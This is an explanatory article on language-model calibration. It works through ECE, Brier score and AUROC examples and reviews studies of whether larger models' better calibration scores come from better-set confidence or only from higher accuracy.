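# Whether larger language models are better calibrated or only more accurate

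## What calibration is and what is being asked about scale

Calibration is how closely a forecaster's confidence matches how often the forecaster is right. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on a hundred days and it rains on about seventy of them, those forecasts are well calibrated. The same check works for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which produce text by predicting one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers ask a model a few thousand questions with known answers, record its confidence in each answer, and check whether, for example, the answers with 70% confidence were right about 70% of the time.

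When researchers compare the calibration of language models of different sizes, the larger ones often score better. But larger models also answer more questions correctly, which makes the result hard to interpret. Their confidence may match their accuracy more closely, or they may score better only because they are right more often.

*Accuracy* is the share of questions a model answers correctly. *Confidence* is the probability the model assigns, or that researchers take it to assign, to its answer being correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define a model as perfectly calibrated if, for every value p, answers with confidence p are correct with probability p. For example, of 100 answers with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct.

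A model can meet that definition without being good at the task. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that always has confidence 0.7 and is right 70% of the time. That model is also perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

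### A worked example

Suppose a model answers twenty questions and gets twelve right, with only three levels of confidence.

| Confidence | Answers | Correct | Accuracy in the group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

A *reliability diagram* plots these groups as points, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model has all its points on the diagonal. Here the points for 0.9 and 0.6 lie below the diagonal, because the model was right less often than its confidence implied, and the point for 0.3 lies above it. As Guo and colleagues warn, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each point represents. A point far from the diagonal may therefore be based on only a few questions.

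*Expected calibration error* (ECE) turns the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over the groups, weighted by group size:

ECE = Σ (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in group − mean confidence in group|

For the table this gives (10/20 × 0.2) + (6/20 × 0.1) + (4/20 × 0.2) = 0.17. Zero is the best possible value.

*Overconfidence* is mean confidence minus accuracy over all the answers; when the difference is negative, the model is *underconfident*. In the example, mean confidence is 0.69 and accuracy is 0.60, so the model is overconfident by 0.09. This is well below the ECE of 0.17 because the model is underconfident on the four answers at 0.3, which partly offsets its overconfidence elsewhere, whereas ECE uses the absolute value of each gap.

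The *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts, is calculated without grouping the answers. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is again better. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the sum, and a wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81. The sum for the twenty answers is 5.22, so the Brier score is 5.22/20 = 0.261.

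ECE measures only calibration, while the Brier score also reflects how well the model tells its better answers from its worse ones. Replacing every confidence in the table with 0.6, the model's overall accuracy, reduces ECE to zero but the Brier score only to 0.24. Setting the confidence of each of the three groups to its own accuracy (0.7, 0.5 and 0.5) also reduces ECE to zero, but it lowers the Brier score to 0.23. The 0.01 difference comes from the model's ability to distinguish between its answers, which ECE does not measure.

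That ability is called *confidence informativeness*. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AUROC is about 0.60 for the table. A model that always reports a confidence of 0.6 has an AUROC of 0.5, which is the value for chance.

A model's confidences rarely fall on just a few values, so researchers have to group them. Some divide the range from 0 to 1 into ten equal intervals, while others put the same number of answers into each group. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that expected calibration error (ECE) depends on this choice and that papers rarely justify it. Researchers also differ on whether to score only the answer the model picked or every option. The difference between an ECE of 0.05 in one study and 0.08 in another may therefore mean very little,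 and comparisons within a study are safer.

### Four ways to read a model's confidence

Researchers have to extract a language model's confidence in each answer, because answers do not come with a single confidence attached. Most of the evidence on scale comes from four methods of doing this.

*Answer-token probability* is the most direct measure of a model's confidence. For a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the researcher reads off the probability the model gives to "A", "B", "C" and "D" as the next token. For a written answer, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of its tokens and usually corrects for length, because any long answer has a tiny product. The result depends heavily on the text that comes before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took fixed answers from five models on four question sets and changed only that preceding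 text. The average token probability of the same answers was 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. Measured after the bare question, the models were underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, but measured after the original prompt, they were overconfident in all 20.

*Verbalized confidence* is the confidence a model states in words or numbers when asked. In *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show the model the question and its own full response, then ask for a confidence from 0 to 100. Other researchers ask for the answer and the number together. The method works on any model that accepts text, including those whose developers keep the token probabilities private.

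*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) measures confidence with *P(True)*. It gives the model a question and a proposed answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and takes the probability on "True" as the confidence. The model judges an answer, as with verbalized confidence, but the researcher reads the result from token probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues found that worked examples in the prompt help a good deal. Without them, the values bunched near 50% and were poorly calibrated.

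*Self-consistency* estimates a model's confidence without asking the model for it. Researchers ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the sampling, and measure how often the answers agree. Yang and colleagues draw ten responses and take the share that match the first. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, draw fifty, group them by meaning so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer, and take the share in the largest group. They also grade the most common answer, so the accuracy they report is that of a vote among fifty responses, which can be well above that of a single response.

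These methods can give quite different results for the same model. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1 on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions from 57 subjects. The model's ECE was 0.057 by answer-token probability, 0.027 by P(True) and 0.173 when it stated its confidence as a percentage. A claim that a model is well calibrated is therefore incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured.

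### Base models and instruction-tuned models

That Llama model was a *base model*, trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. It continues whatever text it receives, so it may follow a question with another question. To make it useful as an assistant, developers train it further to imitate good responses to instructions, and they often add reinforcement learning, which rewards responses that people or a scoring program rate highly. The result is an *instruction-tuned* model, which people normally use through a chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's words from the model's.

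The extra training tends to raise accuracy but worsen calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared base and tuned versions of six models on MMLU, reading confidence from the answer tokens. Tuning alone raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and ECE by 0.131. Using the chat template as well brought the rise in ECE to 0.158. The type of tuning also seems to matter. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one small model, Mistral-7B, and found that the version tuned by imitation was better calibrated than one further trained on preferences between responses.

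Comparing a small base model with a large tuned one is nearly useless for judging the effect of scale, because the comparison mixes the effect of size with that of tuning. Higher accuracy also does not guarantee a better calibration score, because the score gets worse if confidence rises faster than accuracy.

### The claim about scale

*Scale* refers to a model's parameter count (the number of adjustable values inside it), the amount of training data and the computing power used for training. Most of the studies vary only the parameter count, or *size*. An "8B" in a model's name means it has about 8 billion parameters.

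Guo and colleagues found in 2017 that larger image classifiers were more accurate than older, smaller ones but also much more overconfident. *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?* (2020) reported that larger versions of the language model T5 were usually both more accurate and better calibrated, and noted the contrast with image classifiers. Kadavath and colleagues made this claim prominent in 2022 when they found that calibration on multiple-choice questions improves with model size.

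Developers' own documents offer little evidence on this question for current models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results in any of them.

The MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues begin to show why the claim needs care. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three families, and again read confidence from the answer tokens. They ran each tuned model in the table with its chat template.

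| Family | Base accuracy | Base ECE | Base Brier score | Tuned accuracy | Tuned ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 62.8% → 74.0% | 0.066 → 0.057 | 0.171 → 0.123 | 69.1% → 79.3% | 0.167 → 0.109 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 30B | 67.7% → 81.4% | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.171 → 0.114 | 73.0% → 83.2% | 0.242 → 0.137 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 49.5% → 73.0% | 0.062 → 0.103 | 0.197 → 0.142 | 58.1% → 74.5% | 0.421 → 0.245 |

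The larger model is more accurate in every pair. Among the tuned models, it also has the lower ECE in every family. Among the base models, ECE hardly changes with size in two families and gets worse in the third, while the Brier score improves in all three. Whether the larger base models count as "better calibrated" therefore depends on which score one uses, though three pairs on one set of questions can't establish a trend.

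There are three possible answers to what lies behind the better scores of larger models.

One possible explanation for larger models' better calibration scores is that they answer more questions correctly while stating the same confidence. Yang and colleagues give the extreme case of two models that both put confidence 1.0 on every answer, where the more accurate one gets the better ECE and Brier score. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) reports something close to this in eleven instruction-tuned models of 0.5B to 14B parameters. Every model's median stated confidence was between 0.80 and 1.00 on both question sets tested. In the Qwen2.5 family, accuracy on grade-school science questions rose from 33.7% for the smallest model to 91.8% for the largest, while ECE fell from 0.497 to 0.023. Shen attributes the fall to accuracy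 rising towards a confidence level that stayed the same. That probably explains most of it, but perhaps not everything that changed, since AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, also rose from 0.522 to 0.655.

Larger models may also set their confidence better, apart from being right more often. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) offers some evidence from Pythia, a family of base models in many sizes. All of them had similar accuracy on MMLU, only slightly better than random choice, but ECE fell steadily as size increased, so higher accuracy can't explain the improvement. The paper suggests that the larger models may be more aware of their own limits, because their confidence shrank towards lower values. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over four options gets a good ECE at that level of accuracy,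 even though its confidence is the same for questions it gets right and wrong. The result may therefore show only a better general level of confidence.

Calibration may depend little on size, at least among base models. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from 0.5B to 72B, measuring confidence from repeated samples. Base models that answered without first writing out their reasoning were almost always well calibrated, even at 1B and below, and their calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. They acknowledge that other researchers found that base models' calibration improved with size on multiple-choice questions, where confidence comes from a single token. The difference in method may therefore partly explain the different results.

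More than one of these answers can be true. For example, base models could be calibrated at all sizes, while the stated confidence of tuned models becomes better calibrated with size only because the models become more accurate.

The answer matters because people want to use a model's confidence on the questions it finds hard. A company might let a model answer customers and pass doubtful cases to staff. If the model is right nine times out of ten and reports 0.9 every time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. On harder questions, where it is right four times out of ten, it still reports 0.9 and its ECE is 0.5. If a larger model's better calibration score came only from higher accuracy, the company has no more reason to trust its confidence on those questions than the smaller model's.

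One of Shen's models comes close to this case. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the science questions correctly and had a fairly low ECE of 0.068, but its AUROC was 0.509, so its stated confidence was hardly better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, its accuracy fell to 67.1% and its ECE rose to 0.262, but its AUROC was higher, at 0.640. Someone who looked only at ECE would trust the model's confidence more on the science questions, even though it was almost useless there for telling which answers were right.

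## What accuracy alone does to a calibration score

Suppose a model reports the same confidence q for every answer, and call its accuracy a. Since its confidence never changes, any change in its calibration score has to come from accuracy. All the answers fall into one group, so expected calibration error (ECE) is simply the gap between the two numbers:

ECE = |a − q|

In the Brier score, each correct answer contributes (1 − q)² and each wrong answer contributes q². A share a of the answers is correct and a share 1 − a is wrong, which gives

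Brier = a(1 − q)² + (1 − a)q² = q² + a(1 − 2q)

Yang and colleagues use these formulas to argue against comparing the raw scores of models that differ in accuracy. If a model assigns every answer the same confidence, q = 0.9, raising its accuracy from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts ECE from 0.40 to 0.10 and the Brier score from 0.41 to 0.17, even though its confidence still does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

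The lower ECE reflects a real improvement, since a confidence of 0.9 is closer to the truth for a model that is right 80% of the time than for one that is right half the time. But the improvement came entirely from more accurate answers, and it would disappear on questions hard enough to bring accuracy back to 0.5.

Higher accuracy can also make ECE worse. With q = 0.6, raising accuracy from 0.6 to 0.9 raises ECE from 0 to 0.30, because the model becomes underconfident. The Brier score improves over the same range, from 0.24 to 0.18, so the two scores disagree about which model is better. (The Brier score falls as accuracy rises whenever q is above 0.5. Below 0.5 it rises.)

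Underconfidence of this kind occurs in practice. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, describe the reverse effect, in which an underconfident model can get a better ECE because its accuracy falls towards its confidence. One family of image classifiers was underconfident on ordinary photographs, so its ECE could improve on blurred or otherwise corrupted images.

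The constant-confidence formula also gives a rough estimate for the Qwen2.5 models that Shen tested on science questions. If the smallest model was overconfident at every level of confidence, its mean confidence was its accuracy plus its ECE, or 0.337 + 0.497 = 0.834. A model with that mean confidence and the largest model's accuracy of 91.8% would have an ECE of at least 0.084. Accuracy alone could therefore explain a fall in ECE of up to 0.413, about 87% of the observed 0.474. The rest requires a change in confidence. The largest model's ECE was 0.023, and ECE can't be smaller than the gap between mean confidence and accuracy, so its mean confidence was at least 0.918 − 0.023 = 0.895, somewhat higher than the 0.834 estimated for the smallest model.

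### When confidence varies between answers

Most models vary their confidence, so Yang and colleagues prove a more general version in their appendix. They assume that two models have the same distribution of confidence on correct answers and the same distribution on wrong answers, and differ only in accuracy. Let μ1 and σ1² be the mean and variance of confidence on correct answers, and μ0 and σ0² those on wrong answers.

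The average squared distance of a set of numbers from a target is their variance plus the squared distance of their mean from the target. The target is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, so

Brier = a[σ1² + (1 − μ1)²] + (1 − a)[σ0² + μ0²]

Neither bracket depends on the accuracy a, so the Brier score is linear in a. It falls as a rises if the first bracket is smaller than the second, which is usually the case for a model that has high confidence in most of its answers, right or wrong.

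ECE is harder to treat because of the absolute values. But if the model is overconfident in every group, each gap is confidence minus accuracy, and the weighted gaps add up to mean confidence minus accuracy over all the answers:

ECE = aμ1 + (1 − a)μ0 − a = μ0 − a(1 − μ1 + μ0)

For models A and B, the difference is then

ECE_A − ECE_B = (a_B − a_A)(1 − μ1 + μ0)

If mean confidence is 0.9 on right answers (μ1) and 0.8 on wrong answers (μ0), the last factor is 0.9. Each ten-percentage-point gain in accuracy then lowers ECE by 0.09, even though neither mean has changed.

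Overconfidence in every group is a strict condition. For example, suppose a model reports only 1.0 or 0.6. It reports 1.0 on three quarters of its correct answers and half of its wrong ones, so its mean confidence is again 0.9 on correct answers and 0.8 on wrong ones.

| Overall accuracy | Accuracy at confidence 1.0 | Accuracy at confidence 0.6 | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 33% | 0.35 | 0.360 |
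| 70% | 78% | 54% | 0.17 | 0.232 |
| 80% | 86% | 67% | 0.12 | 0.168 |
| 90% | 93% | 82% | 0.11 | 0.104 |

As accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, ECE falls by 0.18, exactly as the formula predicts. Once accuracy passes 75%, the answers given with 0.6 confidence are right more than 60% of the time, so that group becomes underconfident. Its gap then grows with accuracy while the other group's gap shrinks. As a result, ECE falls by only 0.01 between 80% and 90%, while the Brier score keeps falling at the same rate. AUROC is 0.625 in every row because it depends only on the two distributions that the example holds fixed.

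Yang and colleagues present their result as a limiting case and do not claim that real models differ only in accuracy. A larger model may well be less confident when it is wrong. Their assumption also uses one particular definition of unchanged confidence. In the table, a confidence of 1.0 means a 60% chance of being right in the first row and a 93% chance in the last. Someone who relies on the model's confidence could reasonably say that this confidence has changed a great deal.

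The same algebra shows how accuracy can determine which of two models looks better. Suppose a large model is right 90% of the time and always reports 0.9, while a small one is right 60% of the time and reports 0.8 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong. The large model has the better (lower) Brier score, 0.09 against 0.22. If both models were 60% accurate, with their confidence on right and wrong answers unchanged, the small model would still score 0.22, but the large one would score 0.33 because many more of its 0.9 answers would be wrong. This is a *ranking reversal*, in which the model with the better raw score has the worse one after controlling for accuracy. It happens when the advantage from higher accuracy (here 0.24) is larger than the disadvantage at equal accuracy (0.11). Yang and colleagues found many such reversals among real models.

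### Very hard and very easy questions

A model that performs at chance on four-option questions is right about 25% of the time. At that accuracy, its ECE is close to 0 if it spreads its probability evenly across the options and close to 0.75 if it puts all its probability on one option.

Near chance, ECE mainly measures average confidence. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, accuracy is about 25% in every group. The highest of four probabilities that add up to 1 can't be below 0.25, so confidence is at least as high as accuracy in every group, and ECE is about mean confidence minus 0.25. (This doesn't hold if a model states its confidence in words or numbers and goes below 0.25.) ECE therefore improved with size among the Pythia models mainly because their average confidence fell.

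A larger model can also get a worse calibration score despite being more accurate. Suppose a small model guesses with flat probabilities, while a larger one reaches 40% accuracy with a mean confidence of 0.55. The larger model's ECE is at least 0.15, and the small model's is near 0.

With many options, a model can be wrong every time and still get an excellent calibration score. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, prove this for a model that always gives one wrong option slightly more probability than the others. With 1,000 options, its confidence in the chosen answer is about 0.001 and its accuracy is 0, so its ECE is about 0.001 and its Brier score for the chosen answer is about one in a million. If the squared errors are summed over all the options, the Brier score is close to 1, because the correct option also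 gets a probability of only about 0.001.

For this reason they want researchers to report the score over all the options, and they criticise recent work on language model confidence for using only the chosen answer. That advice is difficult to follow for verbalized confidence, because a stated confidence of 80% in one answer doesn't show how the remaining 20% is divided among the other options.

Very easy questions cause a different problem, because a low ECE on them is weak evidence that a model sets its confidence well. Confidence can't exceed 1, so in any group the amount of overconfidence can't exceed the share of wrong answers. If a model is overconfident in every group, its ECE can't exceed 1 minus its accuracy. A model that is right 97% of the time and reports 1.0 for everything is as overconfident as it can be, yet its ECE is only 0.03. A model with 70% accuracy can get an ECE that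 low only if its mean confidence is between 0.67 and 0.73.

Only underconfidence can push ECE above the error rate. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) reports that, in tests on patient records, Llama-3.1-70B chose the right option 95.7% of the time but had an ECE of 0.123. Overconfident groups can contribute at most 0.043 of this, the model's error rate, so at least 0.080 must come from underconfident groups. Llama-3.3-70B had an accuracy of 95.0% and an ECE of 0.039. An accuracy gap of less than one percentage point can hardly explain a threefold difference in ECE, so the difference must come from the models' confidence levels.

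### Errors from small samples

A perfectly calibrated model almost never gets an ECE of exactly zero. Suppose it gives 100 answers with confidence 0.5. On average 50 are correct, but in a particular test the number might be 46 or 55. ECE averages the absolute gaps between confidence and accuracy, so a chance gap of 0.04 in one group of answers can't cancel a chance gap of 0.05 in the opposite direction in another group.

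Gruber and Buettner (2022), in *Better Uncertainty Calibration via Proper Scores for Classification and Beyond*, derive the approximate size of this effect. They treat the measured gap in each group as a normally distributed variable centred on the true gap. If the true gap is zero, the average absolute value of such a variable is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times its standard deviation. For n answers that all have confidence p, this gives

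expected gap ≈ 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

With n = 100, the expected gap is 0.040 at p = 0.5 and 0.017 at p = 0.95. A model whose answers are mostly at 0.95 therefore tends to get a lower ECE than one whose answers are mostly at 0.5, even if both are perfectly calibrated. Below 50% accuracy, the expected gap grows as accuracy rises, from 0.035 at p = 0.25 to 0.040 at p = 0.5.

Even a perfectly calibrated model has a much higher expected ECE on a small question set. Yang and colleagues use GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 expert-level science questions. With ten equal groups of about 20 answers each, a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.5 would have an expected ECE of about 0.09. On the 2,841 questions they take from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, its expected ECE would be about 0.024.

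In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier a million times, each time with 200 answers and 15 groups. The ECE was consistently well above zero. They found that the bias is largest for perfectly calibrated models. When a group has a large true gap, chance makes the measured gap smaller about as often as it makes it larger, so the errors mostly average out.

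Using fewer groups reduces this noise because each group contains more answers, but it introduces an error in the opposite direction. A wide group may mix overconfident and underconfident answers, whose gaps then cancel. After Minderer and colleagues rescaled the confidence of a set of image classifiers, they found a nearly linear relationship between ECE and the error rate, but the number of groups determined whether it was positive or negative. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same answers that more accurate models were either better or worse calibrated.

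They trace this to accuracy. For a version of ECE that squares the gaps, they find that chance adds the following amount to the expected squared gap in a group of n answers:

(variance of correctness + variance of confidence − 2 × covariance of the two)/n

The variance of correctness is p(1 − p), where p is the group's accuracy, so it shrinks as accuracy rises above 50%. The covariance is larger when the model is more confident in its correct answers, which reduces the bias further.

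Several methods reduce the problem. Roelofs and colleagues recommend putting equal numbers of answers in each group and using an estimator that either subtracts the expected noise or chooses the number of groups from the data. *V-ECE* (2026) estimates the gaps on one part of the data and measures the error on another, so a poor estimate of the gaps can only lower the result.

This noise matters little when ECE falls from 0.40 in a small model to 0.10 in a large one. It matters more for base models, where the differences are often tiny. The two Qwen3 base models that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested had ECEs of 0.043 and 0.040, a difference that chance could easily produce on a small question set.

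### The part of the Brier score that depends only on accuracy

The Brier score needs no groups, so it avoids these problems of estimation. But it contains a term that depends on accuracy and nothing else. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the score splits into three parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

*Reliability* is the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. It resembles ECE but squares the gaps instead of taking their absolute values, and lower is better. *Resolution* is the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. It is high when the model's confidence separates answers that are usually right from those that are usually wrong. *Uncertainty* is a(1 − a), where a is overall accuracy.

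In *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, Siegert derives the decomposition by comparing three sets of forecasts: the model's own confidences, the accuracy of each answer's group, and the overall accuracy. In the twenty-answer example used to introduce the Brier score, these score 0.261, 0.23 and 0.24. Reliability is the part of the model's score due to miscalibration, 0.261 − 0.23 = 0.031. Resolution is the improvement from forecasting each group's accuracy instead of the overall accuracy, 0.24 − 0.23 = 0.01. Uncertainty is the score for forecasting the overall accuracy every time, 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, 0.031 − 0.01 + 0.24 = 0.261.

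The uncertainty term is by far the largest of the three here, and confidence has no effect on it. It is 0.25 at 50% accuracy, 0.16 at 80% and 0.09 at 90%. A model that goes from 50% to 90% accuracy improves its Brier score by 0.16 if reliability and resolution stay the same. The term is symmetrical around 50%, where it peaks, so it worsens from 0.1875 to 0.25 when a model goes from 25% to 50% accuracy.

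The decomposition also applies when confidence is constant. There is then only one group, so resolution is zero and the Brier score is (a − q)² + a(1 − a). When accuracy rose from 0.5 to 0.8 at q = 0.9, the score fell by 0.24, with 0.15 from better reliability and 0.09 from the uncertainty term.

If Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues computed the Brier score only for the chosen answer, the uncertainty term can also account for most of the score's improvement with size among the base models they tested.

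| Base models | Fall in a(1 − a) | Fall in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B → 70B | 0.041 | 0.048 |
| Qwen3, 4B → 30B | 0.067 | 0.057 |
| Gemma 3, 4B → 27B | 0.053 | 0.055 |

In the Qwen3 family the term fell by more than the score itself, which means that reliability and resolution taken together got slightly worse.

The larger models' confidence may still be better, even though they look hardly better than the smaller ones after subtracting the uncertainty term, a(1 − a), from the Brier score. Resolution can't exceed a(1 − a), so a more accurate model has less room for it. One can instead divide the difference by a(1 − a), which gives the percentage by which each model's Brier score is below the score it would get by always reporting its own accuracy. That percentage rises with size in every family, from 27% to 36% for Llama, from 22% to 25% for Qwen3 and from 21% to 28% for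 Gemma.

Other ways of splitting the score don't remove accuracy either. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*, writes the Brier score as the sum of three terms that are never negative:

- the squared difference between mean confidence and accuracy
- the squared difference between the standard deviation of confidence and that of the outcomes
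- a penalty for imperfect correlation between confidence and outcomes.

The standard deviation of the outcomes, √(a(1 − a)), appears in both the second and third terms, so accuracy affects all three.

### How a model can get a good ECE with worse confidence

ECE has a further weakness even when accuracy is fixed. Chidambaram and Ge demonstrate it with a method they call *mean replacement recalibration*. They measure a model's accuracy on one set of questions, then report that number as the confidence in every later answer, without changing the answers. Gruber and Buettner had already proved that ECE is zero for any model if this number equals the model's true accuracy.

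Chidambaram and Ge tried this on a widely used image classifier, using 10,000 images to measure accuracy and 40,000 to test the result. They compared it with *temperature scaling*, a standard correction that divides a model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities more or less extreme. The table also gives the negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability the model gave to the correct option; lower is better. The Brier score here covers all 1,000 options.

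| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 85.14% | 0.094 | 0.654 | 0.227 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 0.026 | 0.568 | 0.220 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.002 | 1.447 | 0.275 |

Mean replacement has by far the best ECE, although it discards all the information the model's confidence gave about individual images. Someone who saw only accuracy and ECE would choose it. The other two scores both get worse, partly because the method gives the same probability to every option except the chosen one.

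Chidambaram and Ge name several well-known papers that report only accuracy and ECE or close variants of it, including *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, the 2020 study of T5. They do not dispute those papers' findings, many of which later work has confirmed, but they ask that new work also report a *proper scoring rule*, such as the Brier score or the negative log-likelihood. The expected value of such a score is best when a forecaster reports the true probabilities.

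They also ask authors to choose a measure of calibration error that matches the scoring rule. For the Brier score, this is the squared version of ECE, which corresponds to Murphy's reliability term. They also want reliability diagrams to show how often the model uses each level of confidence, since good calibration at a level the model rarely uses has little value.

These recommendations work well for comparing two corrections of the same model, because accuracy is then the same or nearly the same, and a worse Brier score means the confidence estimates are worse. They work less well for comparing a small model with a large one, because a better Brier score may again come from a(1 − a). But if a paper reports both accuracy and the Brier score for the chosen answer, readers can calculate that term for each model and see how much of the difference it could explain.

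## Size comparisons that leave accuracy free to vary

In a size sweep, researchers give the same questions to models of several sizes and compare the scores. Accuracy usually rises with size, so an improvement in expected calibration error (ECE) is hard to interpret without knowing whether mean confidence also changed.

Few papers report mean confidence, but readers can usually work out a range for it, because it can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. With an accuracy of 0.70 and an ECE of 0.10, for example, mean confidence must be between 0.60 and 0.80.

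### Base models on multiple-choice questions

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested base models with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters. They used MMLU, TruthfulQA, two other question sets and all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG Bench, a large collection of tests from many research groups. In almost all cases, ECE fell as model size increased. It also fell when they put five worked examples before each question.

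"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" left out models below 800 million parameters because they did poorly on many of the tests. These were the models most likely to score near chance, where ECE mainly measures average confidence. The paper also used a favourable format, in which the model sees lettered options and answers with a letter. Calibration was worse in BIG Bench's default format, which requires the model to write out the answer. The paper says this was expected, since a model may divide its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Replacing the last option with "none of the above" lowered accuracy and worsened calibration, and even the 52B model chose that option too rarely. The paper's result therefore applies to models that can compare a few concrete options.

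"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" plots ECE against accuracy for each BIG Bench task, with accuracy rescaled so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and finds no noticeable correlation. This is some evidence against constant confidence, because a model with the same high confidence on every task would have a much worse ECE on the hard ones. But the plot compares tasks rather than models of different sizes, so it doesn't directly test the claim about scale. ECE is also noisy on small tasks, which could hide a correlation.

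Kadavath and colleagues don't report mean confidence for each size, but the MMLU results of Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues allow an estimate for newer base models. Mean confidence was at most 0.720 for the 4B Qwen3 model and at least 0.774 for the 30B one. For Gemma 3, it was at most 0.557 at 4B and at least 0.627 at 27B. The ranges for the two Llama models overlap. In at least two families, then, both confidence and accuracy rose with size. In the Pythia models, which all scored near chance, confidence changed but accuracy hardly did.

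Low accuracy can also make small models look better at judging their answers than they are. Kadavath and colleagues had their models write answers to trivia, arithmetic, word problems and programming tasks, then judge those answers with P(True). On arithmetic, word problems and code, the Brier score showed little of the expected improvement with size. The small models got almost everything wrong, so they could score well by giving every answer a P(True) near 0. A model that is right 2% of the time and gives every answer a P(True) of 0 gets a Brier score of 0.02. A model that is right half the time would need to judge each answer almost perfectly to match that score.

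One of their experiments comes closer to separating the two explanations. Models of one size wrote the answers, and models of other sizes judged them. The share of correct answers in a given set is the same for every judge, so differences in AUROC must come from the judges, and larger judges did better. The smaller models' answers were also easier for every judge to classify, so a larger model judging its own answers has a harder task. But AUROC doesn't measure whether the level of P(True) is right, and a larger judge may detect a wrong answer simply because it could have answered the question correctly itself.

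### Image classifiers

The relationship between size, accuracy and calibration looks different in image classifiers. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 of them from 16 families, mostly on ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. After temperature scaling, which removes most general over- or underconfidence, the larger models in most families were more accurate but had a slightly higher ECE.

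In the Vision Transformer family, for example, the larger of two models had a lower error rate than the smaller (11.8% against 19.4%) but a higher ECE (0.017 against 0.010). Its mean confidence was also higher, at least 0.865 against at most 0.816, so confidence rose with accuracy but matched it a little less closely.

More training data improved accuracy without a consistent effect on ECE. Minderer and colleagues trained BiT models on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before adapting them to ImageNet. For one of the smaller models, the ECEs after temperature scaling were 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185. Since accuracy rose, confidence must have risen by nearly the same amount. Training a larger BiT model for longer cut its error rate from 23.2% to 17.6% but raised its ECE slightly, from 0.019 to 0.028.

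If accuracy alone determined ECE, all families would have the same ECE at the same error rate. Minderer and colleagues found that they don't. For some families, a power law describes the relationship well:

ECE = a × (error rate)^k

The constants a and k differ between families. For example, if k were 1 in two families but a were 0.1 in one and 0.2 in the other, their ECEs at an error rate of 20% would be 0.02 and 0.04. In the actual results, Vision Transformers were better calibrated than BiT models at any given accuracy, and changing the size of a BiT model didn't close the gap. Minderer and colleagues suspect the architecture is responsible, because the two best-calibrated families don't use convolutions, the sliding filters of older image models.

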